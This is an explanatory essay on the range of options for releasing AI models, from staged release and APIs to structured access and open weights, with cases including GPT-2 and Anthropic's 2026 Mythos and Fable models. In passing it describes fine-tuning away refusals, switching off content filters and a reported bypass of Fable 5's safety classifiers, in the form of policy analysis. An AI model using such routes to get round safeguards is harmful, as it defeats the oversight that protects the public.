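# Beyond "Release" vs. "Not Release": the range of options for publishing AI models

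## What Sastry's essay argued and what it answered

The developer of an AI model has to decide who else may use, study or change it, and in what form. Researchers call this the release decision and have often discussed it as a choice between publishing the model and keeping it private. In October 2021 the AI policy researcher Girish Sastry argued against that framing in *Beyond "Release" vs. "Not Release"*, a short commentary published by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Later writers quote Sastry's suggestion that "there may be a vast and underexplored design space of release options."

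A release option is a combination of what a developer shares, with whom, when and under what conditions. Having more than two options matters because outside access has both benefits and dangers. A developer who can only release a model or withhold it gets either all of the benefits and dangers or none of them. More options may allow the developer to let outsiders find a model's faults without giving the model to everyone who might abuse it.

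This account of the essay relies on works that cite it, above all *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a May 2022 proposal by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues. The proposal quotes the sentence above and credits Sastry with the argument that release is not a binary decision. Sastry had been close to such decisions, having co-authored the papers in which OpenAI presented its large language model GPT-3, in 2020, and Codex, a model trained on computer code, in 2021. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists OpenAI's Policy Research team as his most recent post in an undated profile, *Girish Sastry*.

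### Weights, APIs and control

A trained model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data, so the final weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file, code to load it and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples. This shifts the weights and so changes how the model behaves. Fine-tuning is commonly used to turn a general model into a specialized tool, such as one for summarizing contracts, but it can also remove a restriction that the developer trained into the model.

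An application programming interface, or API, lets people use a model without giving them a copy. The user's program sends a request, such as a passage of text to continue, to the provider's servers, which run the model and return the output. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way. Because the provider receives every request, it can log, filter or refuse any of them, and it can close the account of a user who breaks the rules. Liang and colleagues name monitoring use and revoking access as the two powers that an API preserves. Some research is impossible through an API. Inventing a new fine-tuning method, for example, requires the weights themselves.

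*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, AI as Normal Technology's summary of later research on open models, says that once a model's weights are public, limits on its use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore. The release is also irreversible. For this reason, the research it summarizes still divides models into two groups, based on whether their weights are widely available, though it acknowledges that the ways of releasing a model form a gradient.

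This is a serious point in favor of the binary view, because publishing the weights is the only release option that a developer cannot reverse. But Sastry's claim still holds, because there are many options short of publishing the weights, and a developer can try one of them and then withdraw it. Liang and colleagues give two examples that are neither API access nor publication. In one, the developer runs an experiment for an outside researcher and reports the results, which gives very strong oversight but makes the developer's staff a bottleneck and rules out interactive work. In the other, researchers work with the weights directly, but inside a computing environment that the developer controls.

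Developers were already releasing models in different ways when Sastry wrote the essay. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favored broadly open release. OpenAI offered API access to the general public, Microsoft offered it to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. If public weights were the only test, the models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind would all count as "not released", even though an academic with API access can learn a good deal that a reader of a paper cannot.

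### The Stanford report and its release board

Sastry was responding to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which more than 100 researchers published on 18 August 2021 to mark the launch of CRFM (Axios, *AI's shaky foundations*, 2021). The report had 212 pages, and its contributors were 32 faculty members and 117 research scientists, postdocs and students, according to Marcus and Davis's *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021). It introduced the term "foundation model", which Bommasani and Liang's *Reflections on Foundation Models* defines as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

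The response was large, and Stanford CRFM collected part of it in *Commentaries Responding to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"*. Sastry's essay was about how models are released, but most of the other commentaries were about different subjects. Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, doubted that language models without contact with the physical world could be a foundation for AI. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, thought that the Stanford group had not followed its own remarks on emergence to their conclusion. Blodgett and Madaio (2021), in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, wrote about schools and learning.

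The Stanford group had covered that subject in "Release and Auditing", section 5.6.4 of its report. Its case for access begins with the small number of teams able to build a foundation model. Even together, these teams are too few and too alike to think of every beneficial use, or every test that might reveal what a model can do, so outsiders need to be able to examine it.

One way to give outsiders access is staged release, which OpenAI describes as the gradual release of a family of models over time and tried in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. The Stanford group saw a problem with letting a developer pick its own early users, because the developer could be accused of favoritism and of managing the public's view of its product. Auditors who publish embarrassing outputs may also fear losing access to the next model. The group proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or else federal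 auditors, ensure that people from many disciplines and parts of society get early access. If such a board controlled access, auditors would have less reason to please the developer.

Sastry also counted wider adaptation among the benefits of open publication. Some language models carry over what they learn in one language to another, so open publication can help speakers of languages that have little text and little commercial appeal. But Sastry cautioned that many people lack the computing power even to load a large model, let alone modify it, and that publishing the weights doesn't change this. He pointed to technical work that might reduce the computing power needed, such as distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce much of a large one's performance.

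The Stanford group weighed these benefits against the harm from misuse, and separated misusers by whether they could build a similar model themselves. A government or other well-funded organization planning a disinformation campaign or a cyberattack probably could. Withholding a model would hardly stop it, so its misuse should not weigh heavily in the decision. That leaves the harm from people who could use a model but not build one, and the report gives spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating on tests as examples. The group judged that the benefits of release outweigh these harms.

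That was a reasonable judgment for the models of 2021, but it holds only as long as the people in the middle can do fairly little damage with what they get. If a more capable model lets them do what previously took a well-funded organization, the harm that the Stanford group set aside has to be counted. Liang and Bommasani, who had both worked on the report, were more guarded nine months later. They and their co-authors wrote that publishing every foundation model might stop being acceptable even if it was acceptable at the time.

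The judgment, whether the benefit of release exceeds the harm, also has the yes-or-no form that Sastry's title rejects. It puts everyone who uses "a released model or API" into a single class. But a provider can close a spammer's API account and can't take back the weights from a spammer who has them. Both the harm and the benefit differ between the two cases, so a single answer may well be wrong for one of them. The release board was itself a departure from the binary, since it would decide who gets access and in what order. The next section of the report applies the non-binary point to an earlier decision, whether to build a model at all.

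Bommasani and Liang replied to the commentaries in October 2021. They answered Malik's point about contact with the physical world and defended the name "foundation model" at length, but on release they expressed only a general wish for wider access. Liang and colleagues replied more fully in their May 2022 proposal, where they started from Sastry's design space and defined it by what to release, to whom, when and how.

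### The menu of 2019

Three of those four coordinates were already in print when Sastry wrote. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) considered how researchers should publish work on artificial audio, video, images and text that criminals or propagandists might exploit. They said explicitly that the question is not binary, and warned that treating it as binary tends to polarize the debate. They then listed options under three headings.

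| Dimension | Options that Ovadya and Whittlestone list |
|---|---|
| Content | a system ready to run; a system that others can modify; source code; training data; trained models; a paper or concept; ideas for harmful uses |
| Timing | at once; on a set date; after periodic reviews of the risk; after an outside event, such as a replication by someone else; in stages of increasing power |
| Distribution | the public; applicants whom the developer approves case by case; people or organizations cleared for a given safety level; trusted research communities |

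Choosing one entry from each row gives 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 combinations, which gives some support to the word "vast". The figure is only a rough indication, because some combinations make little sense and a developer can release several kinds of content together. It also leaves out the degrees that the two authors allow within many entries, such as how much detail a paper contains.

Ovadya and Whittlestone base this range of options on their account of how research leads to harm. They distinguish three hazards by the kind of wrongdoer each one helps. Ready-to-use software helps people with hardly any technical skill or only a weak wish to do harm. Models, code and training data help people who have some skill but lack first-rate researchers. Publicity alone helps people who had not realized that the technology could serve them. A laboratory that publishes a paper but withholds the working program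 therefore hinders the first group while doing little about a competent team. Their example is Face2Face, a technique for altering a person's facial expressions in live video. Its creators did not share their code, and three years later nobody had made it into an easily usable product, which Ovadya and Whittlestone believe made harmful use much less likely.

Companies were using other options on the list, or similar ones. Synthesia, which makes synthetic video, worked only with clients it had vetted. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, required users to speak particular phrases, so that a recording of someone else's voice would not be enough to clone it.

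Ovadya and Whittlestone separated these options from the rules for choosing among them. The options are one component of a release system, which would also need a "release rubric" saying when to use each option, procedures for applying the rubric to a case, someone to decide who gets access, training for researchers, and institutions to manage the whole system. They worked out only the options. The separation is useful because two people can agree on what the options are while disagreeing about which to take. The Stanford board of 2021 would have provided two of the other components, someone to decide who gets access and an institution to run the process.

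Ovadya and Whittlestone thought that problems would remain even with more release options. Two pieces of research that look harmless may become dangerous in combination. Progress may come in steps so small that no single one seems worth withholding. Some of a field's goals are open to abuse. For example, a program that converses convincingly can support people or manipulate them. If some laboratories hold back, others may publish anyway and gain an advantage. Restriction can also concentrate power in a few research groups and frighten the public by making an advance look more threatening than it is. Ovadya and Whittlestone made a fairly modest claim for careful release. Access can seldom be narrowed once it has been widened (they call this an "access ratchet"), and slowing the ratchet may leave time to build defenses.

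The idea that release is not binary was two years old when Sastry put it forward, and Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper had already listed some of the alternatives. That paper was mainly about research results, in a field where the likely abuses, such as impersonation and fraud, were fairly easy to name. Sastry applied the idea to foundation models, which can be adapted to tasks their developers never considered, so a developer has to choose a release option without knowing most of the uses.

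The means of release had changed too. The 2019 list does not mention access through an API, which lets outsiders use a model without receiving it. By 2021 this had become an important way to offer a large language model, and its absence from a careful list is some evidence for the other adjective in Sastry's sentence, "underexplored". Toby Shevlane, a researcher who had studied how AI laboratories share their work, later built his idea of structured access around controls of this kind. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranged the options in order, from fully closed to fully open.

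## Setting out the release options

Three frameworks can help a developer work out which options exist for a particular model beyond releasing it or not. Liang and colleagues offer four questions, and every set of answers is a release option. Solaiman's gradient puts the options in order so that people can compare releases of different models. Shevlane's structured access is a design for one kind of option, in which people use a model under the developer's controls.

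### Four questions

Releasing a model raises the questions of what to release, to whom, when and how. Liang and colleagues use "release" to mean giving outside researchers access. They leave commercial products aside, though a company could ask the same questions about a product.

Under "what", *Beyond "Release" vs. "Not Release"* separates direct assets from indirect ones. Direct assets give access to a model that already exists. The weakest form of access is having the developer run queries on a researcher's behalf. API access is stronger, and having the weights is strongest. Indirect assets help people understand how the developer built the model, or build one themselves. They are a paper, the code, the training data and computing power.

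The distinction matters because a developer can keep a model's weights secret but publish a paper detailed enough that a well-funded organization could rebuild the model from it. Liang and colleagues think that papers in practice leave out too much for this, and that outsiders would also need the code, the data and the computing power. Someone with only a laptop couldn't rebuild the model even with the paper, code and data. The risk of sharing an asset therefore depends on who receives it, so a developer can't decide what to share before deciding with whom to share it.

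The proposal sorts the people "to whom" a model could be released into three rings. The inner ring is colleagues the developer knows and trusts, the middle ring is people the developer approves after they answer a public call, and the outer ring is the general public. Trust decreases and diversity increases from the inner ring to the outer. Liang and colleagues consider the middle ring particularly important. It admits strangers, which partly addresses the Stanford group's worry about developers who pick their own early users, while still keeping out people with no stated purpose.

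When to release a model depends more on conditions than on dates. Some conditions concern the model itself, such as its results on safety tests. Others concern outside circumstances, such as which other models exist and how much time has passed. For example, before a developer opens a model to the public, researchers should have had time to analyze it and the model should have met a safety standard.

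"How" covers what the developer does after the release, the question missing from Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 list. Liang and colleagues compare a released model to software that needs maintenance. They say users should be able to report faults publicly, as programmers file bug reports, and the developer should tell users when it changes or retires the model.

The four questions help developers find options they might otherwise miss. For example, a developer might give the weights to a few colleagues now, open an API to approved applicants after safety tests, and publish a paper for everyone. But the questions don't provide a way to rank the options. They can't be used to decide whether a developer that publishes its training data and keeps its model private is more open than one that does the reverse.

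### Six levels

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, set out six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. She reviewed generative AI systems that developers had publicized between 2018 and 2022. She cites Sastry's essay for "the many options for system releases".

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | no access; at most an announcement or selected outputs | Gopher, a DeepMind language model |
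| Gradual or staged | the system in steps, with time between them to study harms | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | simple input and output through the developer's own interface | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | queries from the user's own programs, and sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | the model itself, but not every component, such as the training data | OPT-175B, a Meta language model |
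| Fully open | every component, for everyone | GPT-J, an EleutherAI language model |

Solaiman placed each system by its original release, so GPT-2 counts as staged although anyone can now download it.

She describes a trade-off in which more open releases let outsiders audit and study a system more thoroughly but make its risks harder to control. A Midjourney user can type a description and look at the picture, which may be enough to notice a bias but not to explain it. An API allows more systematic testing. EleutherAI, for example, used its own testing software on OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind it. The provider can still track its users and limit how much each one generates. A downloaded model allows more thorough research, but a malicious user can switch off the content filter.

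Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters, or weights, were generally released more openly, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. She suggests that stronger models may need more safeguards, but also notes that many large companies can now build a model and keep it to themselves. Either could explain the trend, so the trend alone is not evidence that caution motivated the companies.

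A single scale hides differences between models at the same level. Gopher is fully closed on the gradient, although DeepMind published a paper about it, which Liang and colleagues count as the release of an indirect asset. Solaiman also treats gating as a separate choice, since a developer can restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to selected people or offer it to everyone. One model may therefore have a hundred users while another at the same level has a million.

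### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the file.

Shevlane argues that withholding some of a model's files is a poor way to prevent abuse. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could then either produce no text or find substitute code online and produce everything, including the offensive output. Sharing more or less information would not have limited them to acceptable replies. Developers also cannot take information back once they have shared it, and users can easily pass it on.

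Structured access instead relies on two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purposes, and which of its abilities they can access. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or turn away applicants who plan to diagnose patients. Turning applicants away has the advantage that a medical translator can still use the model.

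Controls on modification and reproduction help prevent users from getting around the controls on use. Without them, users could fine-tune the restrictions away, or rebuild the model and hand out copies without vetting the recipients. The simplest protection is to keep the weights and training code private.

Shevlane's main example is the GPT-3 API. OpenAI (2020) launched it in June as a private beta, a trial for selected users. Customers needed approval, and every application built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before it went live. Reviewers considered how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and what its builder would do about misuse. OpenAI also said it would end access for uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

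By the time Shevlane wrote, OpenAI had sorted uses of GPT-3 into three groups: those it generally considered safe, such as extracting keywords; those it banned, such as spam; and those it judged case by case, such as social media posts. It wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots, but a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. A developer could make one by putting a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including one where the chatbot declines a question about a presidential election because it answers only mathematics questions. GPT-3 continues the text it receives, so it would probably follow the pattern. OpenAI could see what the application sent, so in theory it could notice if the developer later dropped the restriction.

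The same arrangement limits modification, because users never hold the weights. They could try to train a rival model on GPT-3's answers, which Shevlane calls model stealing, but a cap on the number of queries makes this harder. The provider can still allow changes it approves. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (December 2021) announced that developers could fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data with a single command. One customer raised its share of correct outputs from 83% to 95% this way. Shevlane suggests that researchers who study a model's inner workings could similarly send the developer a program, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results.

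OpenAI chose an API for income as well as safety, and pointed out that its models were too large for most organizations to run. GPT-3 therefore shows that structured access is workable for a company that can charge for it. A university laboratory would have to pay for servers and reviewers without that income. Shevlane recognizes this problem and proposes a shared organization that would host many developers' models and decide who may use which abilities.

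Solaiman's gradient describes the whole range of release options without saying which one a model should use, while Shevlane recommends one part of that range, structured access, and works out how to implement it. Structured access overlaps with the gradient's API level, but they aren't the same. An API with no vetting, rules or monitoring would still be at the API level, but would hardly count as structured access. Conversely, Liang and colleagues count weights that researchers use inside the developer's own computing environment as structured access. Shevlane also extends the idea to software on the user's own device. A self-driving car, for instance, can't rely on an internet connection, so its maker might encrypt the weights or design the model to fail if anyone changes them. Shevlane expects such protections to be weaker than keeping the model on a server.

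One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that people who download a model gain the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. Giving them a say would require governments or independent bodies to set the rules for access. Shevlane also doubts that the weak gain most from unrestricted technology, since an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. Shevlane is right about downloads, but API users have no say over how others use the model either. OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3, judged the applications and collected the fees. The objection stands unless someone outside the company can overrule such decisions.

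### Two cases that do not fit the scale

Staged release fits awkwardly among Solaiman's six levels. The other five describe what access outsiders have at a given moment, but staged release is a schedule that can pass through several levels. Its place next to "fully closed" is also odd for GPT-2, because OpenAI published the weights of the smaller versions in the early stages, which is access that no API provides.

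The term has acquired a second meaning. For GPT-2, it meant publishing a family of models one after another, from small to large. With GPT-3, as OpenAI recounted in 2024, the plan was to "broaden access over time", so more and more people could use the same model. The image generator DALL·E 2 followed this pattern. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), DALL·E 2 went to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022. OpenAI was adding 1,000 users a week in April, and by September anyone could sign up and more than 1.5 million people were using it.

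If something goes wrong during a staged release, a developer can narrow access to a hosted model, but it can't withdraw models it has already published. A company that promises a staged release therefore needs to explain which kind it means before readers can tell whether the release could be reversed. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews, accordingly treats GPT-2's staged release, in which ever larger models were published, and the GPT-3 platform as separate cases. The four questions of Liang and colleagues also separate the two kinds of staging, because larger models change the answer to "what" and more users change the answer to "to whom".

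Apertus 1.5, a pair of models from a project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS, is harder to place at the open end of the scale. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) calls the models fully open because the weights, data, code, training recipes and guiding values are all public. The weights carry the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but they sit behind a gated download that records the user's acceptance of an acceptable-use policy. The gate also lets the team send updates to people who deploy the models.

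Solaiman's definition of "fully open" rules out gating, so on a strict reading Apertus 1.5 is only downloadable. But her downloadable systems differ from fully open ones mainly because their developers withhold some components, and the Apertus team publishes every component. Her account of gating doesn't fit well either, because she describes people selecting users to block risky uses, whereas requiring a record of consent excludes only those who refuse to give it.

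BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience project, makes the line look more arbitrary. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* lists it as fully open, although its license forbids certain uses. The Apertus team put its conditions on the download page instead. It is hard to see why conditions there should keep a model out of the fully open category when conditions in a license do not. In Shevlane's terms, Apertus 1.5 has a light control on use and no effective control on modification because, as Xu and colleagues accept, anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals.

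### From availability to access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) revises Solaiman's earlier framework by distinguishing whether a component is available from whether people can use it. It divides access into three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money a user needs. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, the ability to fine-tune and the skill required. Utility is what the system offers a particular user, such as the languages it handles or the length of text it accepts.

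One comparison covered two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, and two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four were among the strongest of their kind on a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025. Llama's weights were free to download, but running the model at its original precision required about $300,000 of graphics processors, not counting servers. DeepSeek v3 required about $256,000 of processors. Most people would therefore use even the open-weight models through someone else's servers and pay by the token, a short piece of text. A million tokens of output cost $1.10 from DeepSeek v3, $15 from Claude, $16 from Llama and $30 from GPT-4. Claude was thus slightly cheaper to use than Llama, despite being closed.

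Each of the four models also had a chat interface, an API, some way to fine-tune it and a customized license. The closed models could also take images as input, and DeepSeek v3 covered the most languages. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that similar considerations apply to open and closed weights.

In a talk on *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) gave an example of how much an easy interface can matter. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. ChatGPT's weights are closed, but someone with no technical training can use it. A university researcher, meanwhile, may be unable to run an open model that needs a rack of processors. Solaiman also said she had missed, in her 2023 paper, how widely people would build open-weight models, particularly small ones, into other systems.

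The comparison is persuasive about who can use a model, but less informative about who can stop them. All four models get a "yes" for fine-tuning, but OpenAI can inspect or refuse a job because it runs on OpenAI's servers, while Meta has no such control over jobs on other people's servers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can monitor a model that a user runs locally. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning can override a closed model's safeguards, so the provider's advantage is only partial. The three kinds of access are best added to the earlier frameworks, since they show how many people a release will reach in practice.

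### One model in three frameworks

GPT-3 shows why a developer might want more than one framework. It stayed at the API level of the gradient from June 2020 to the end of 2021, but other parts of its release changed. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, while other customers kept using the API (OpenAI, 2020). In November 2021, OpenAI removed the API waiting list for developers in supported countries, which it said its progress on safeguards had made possible (OpenAI, 2021). The table leaves out the Microsoft license, which would need its own column.

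| Framework | GPT-3 API in June 2020 | GPT-3 API at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions: what | API access and a paper | also fine-tuning with a single command |
| Four questions: to whom | approved customers and a few academics | any developer in a supported country |
| Four questions: when | a private beta, while OpenAI studied risks | general sign-up, after work on safeguards |
| Four questions: how | OpenAI updates the models and works with users on bias | OpenAI has added models, including the Instruct series |
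| Gradient | API, gated | API, without a waiting list |
| Structured access: use | approval of customers, review of applications, loss of access for misuse | applications still need approval |
| Structured access: modification | weights stay with OpenAI | users can fine-tune, but only through OpenAI |

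## Choosing an option and widening access

OpenAI gave more people access to GPT-3 in stages, and at each stage it could have stopped or restricted access again. Before widening access, a developer needs to know whether it can reverse the decision, how much more harm people could do than they can already, and what evidence would justify going ahead.

### Which steps a developer can undo

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after launching them. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models. The company later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable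 5 returned the next day.

Once a model's weights are public, no order can recall it. *AI as Normal Technology* summarizes research by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who consider this a good reason to sort models into open and closed. They accept that release has many dimensions, citing Sastry's essay, but they call a model open whenever its weights are widely available, even if the license forbids some uses and the training data is secret. They call this division "reductive, but useful".

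Their reason is that releasing the weights changes several things at once. More people can get the model, alter it more deeply, and run it on their own machines. The developer can no longer withdraw it and usually can't see how people use it. This objection to the gradient is harder to answer than a complaint about untidy categories. If every option that releases the weights has these five properties, a developer's choice among those options may have little effect on misuse.

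The distinction isn't always clear. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company hosting an open model could help its developer monitor use. A recall isn't complete either, because users keep the answers they have already received. The objection is still mostly right about the last step, publishing the weights, but it is much less useful for deciding on earlier steps, such as whether to serve fifty organizations or the whole public.

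A developer that is unsure about a model should therefore try the reversible options first, so that it can still act if the model turns out to be dangerous. If the model turns out to be harmless, the delay will have kept people from using the weights in the meantime, which is a large loss for some researchers.

### How much a release adds

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that developers should not publish the weights of some future models, "at least initially". They accepted that open publication had done far more good than harm for most software. The usual explanation is that openness helps defenders more than attackers, but they worried that this would not hold for very capable models. An attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards and train in new abilities. Defenders need much longer to study a flaw and often have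 no simple fix for it. Even when they have one, they can't make other people install it, and attackers have good reason to keep the faulty version.

They didn't think the models of 2023 had clearly reached the danger point, which they defined by extreme harms such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. They also acknowledged that a model might become safe to publish later, as society grew more resilient and safeguards improved.

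Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called for judging open models by their marginal risk, which much of this debate had left out. Marginal risk is the risk of deliberate misuse that an open model adds to what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, the model's ability to produce them is weak evidence against publishing it. The researchers reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly measured marginal risk.

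The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Seger and colleagues were writing about future models, while Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues were judging the evidence on existing ones and expected the risk to change with the models and with society's defenses. They disagree about what to do when nobody has good evidence. A lack of measurements does not show that the risk is low, and it seems reasonable to expect the developer to measure the risk before taking a step that nobody can reverse.

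Findings of low marginal risk also go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues cited the automated search for software vulnerabilities as a case of low marginal risk. Two years later, Anthropic restricted a model largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting them.

A weakness of the test is that its baseline moves, because each published model becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next. Ten releases could each pass by adding only a little risk, even though nobody would have approved all ten together. GPT-2 shows how this can happen within a single staged release.

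### GPT-2 in four sizes

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the model could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It therefore released the four versions of the model over nine months, from smallest to largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the stages.

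| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | a paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | a first report on social impacts and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | an updated report and a better detector |

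Between stages, OpenAI and four research partners studied the larger versions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all continuing the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest.

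The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote in November that such a small increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. This was a marginal-risk argument, though the term was not yet common. But the baseline was a model that OpenAI had published only three months earlier. The increase was 0.19 points over that model, but 0.84 points over the version published in May. Averages may also be the wrong measure, since a propagandist can generate many stories and use the best. Nineteen readers gave the largest version full marks on all three questions, while fourteen did so for the next largest.

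Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models generated text that used the vocabulary of their sources and mostly matched the ideology. Fine-tuning also made an existing detector much worse at recognizing the text as machine-written.

OpenAI's best detector identified text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Suppose that it makes errors on 5% of both human and machine text, and that one in every hundred posts on a website comes from GPT-2. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than four in five of its flags would be false. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

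OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign that they were writing code to do this, and most seemed to know little about machine learning. It could not monitor governments or sophisticated criminals this way, and it knew several governments had experimented with the model.

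OpenAI published the full version because the increase in credibility was small, it had observed no misuse, and people had found good uses for the smaller versions, such as correcting grammar and completing code. It also wanted to help researchers build detectors. Withholding the model was also achieving less by then. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one student team had published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

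None of this shows that the staging prevented harm. Misuse of GPT-2 may have been rare because the delay gave others time to prepare or because the model wasn't useful enough to criminals, or it may only have seemed rare because the people who misused it went undetected. There was no case of GPT-2 being published all at once to compare with the staged release. The conditions for stopping the release were also vague. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version might change its plans, but it set no threshold for either, so it was hard to say whether the Middlebury and detection results were a reason to stop when they arrived.

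The Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of its own language model, Grover. Its head, Oren Etzioni, praised the intent behind GPT-2's staged release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and had to create them. The GPT-2 release was useful practice even if the model was never very dangerous, because it produced a working procedure and a list of things that were hard to measure.

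### Mythos and Fable

In 2026 Anthropic released a model in stages, changing who could use it and which of its abilities they could use. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the company's warning that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own products. The program, Project Glasswing, began with roughly 50 partners. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

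Anthropic had said it would widen access further only once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it judged that it had them and launched Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a classifier detects a risky request about hacking, an older, weaker model answers instead and the user is told. The same happens with most requests about biology or chemistry. The older model answered in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data.

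| Date in 2026 | The general public | Selected organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | no access | Mythos Preview, for about 50 partners |
| 2 June | no access | Anthropic invites about 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Fable 5 suspended | Mythos 5 suspended |
| 1 July | Fable 5 restored | Mythos 5 restored for some US organizations |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, by application |

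OpenAI had tested GPT-2 to learn whether it was harmless enough to publish. Before the June launch, Anthropic already thought its model was dangerous without safeguards, so it tested whether people could get past them. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bug bounty failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a whole range of harmful behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them in time. To do this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

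Those results support offering Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers, but not publishing its weights. The classifiers are not part of the weights, so anyone who obtained the weights would have something much closer to Mythos 5.

The government's order of 12 June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic responded with a marginal-risk comparison, in which it found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the bypass added little risk, but it doesn't show how much a better bypass would add, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique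 in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. OpenAI could not have fixed GPT-2 this way after publishing it.

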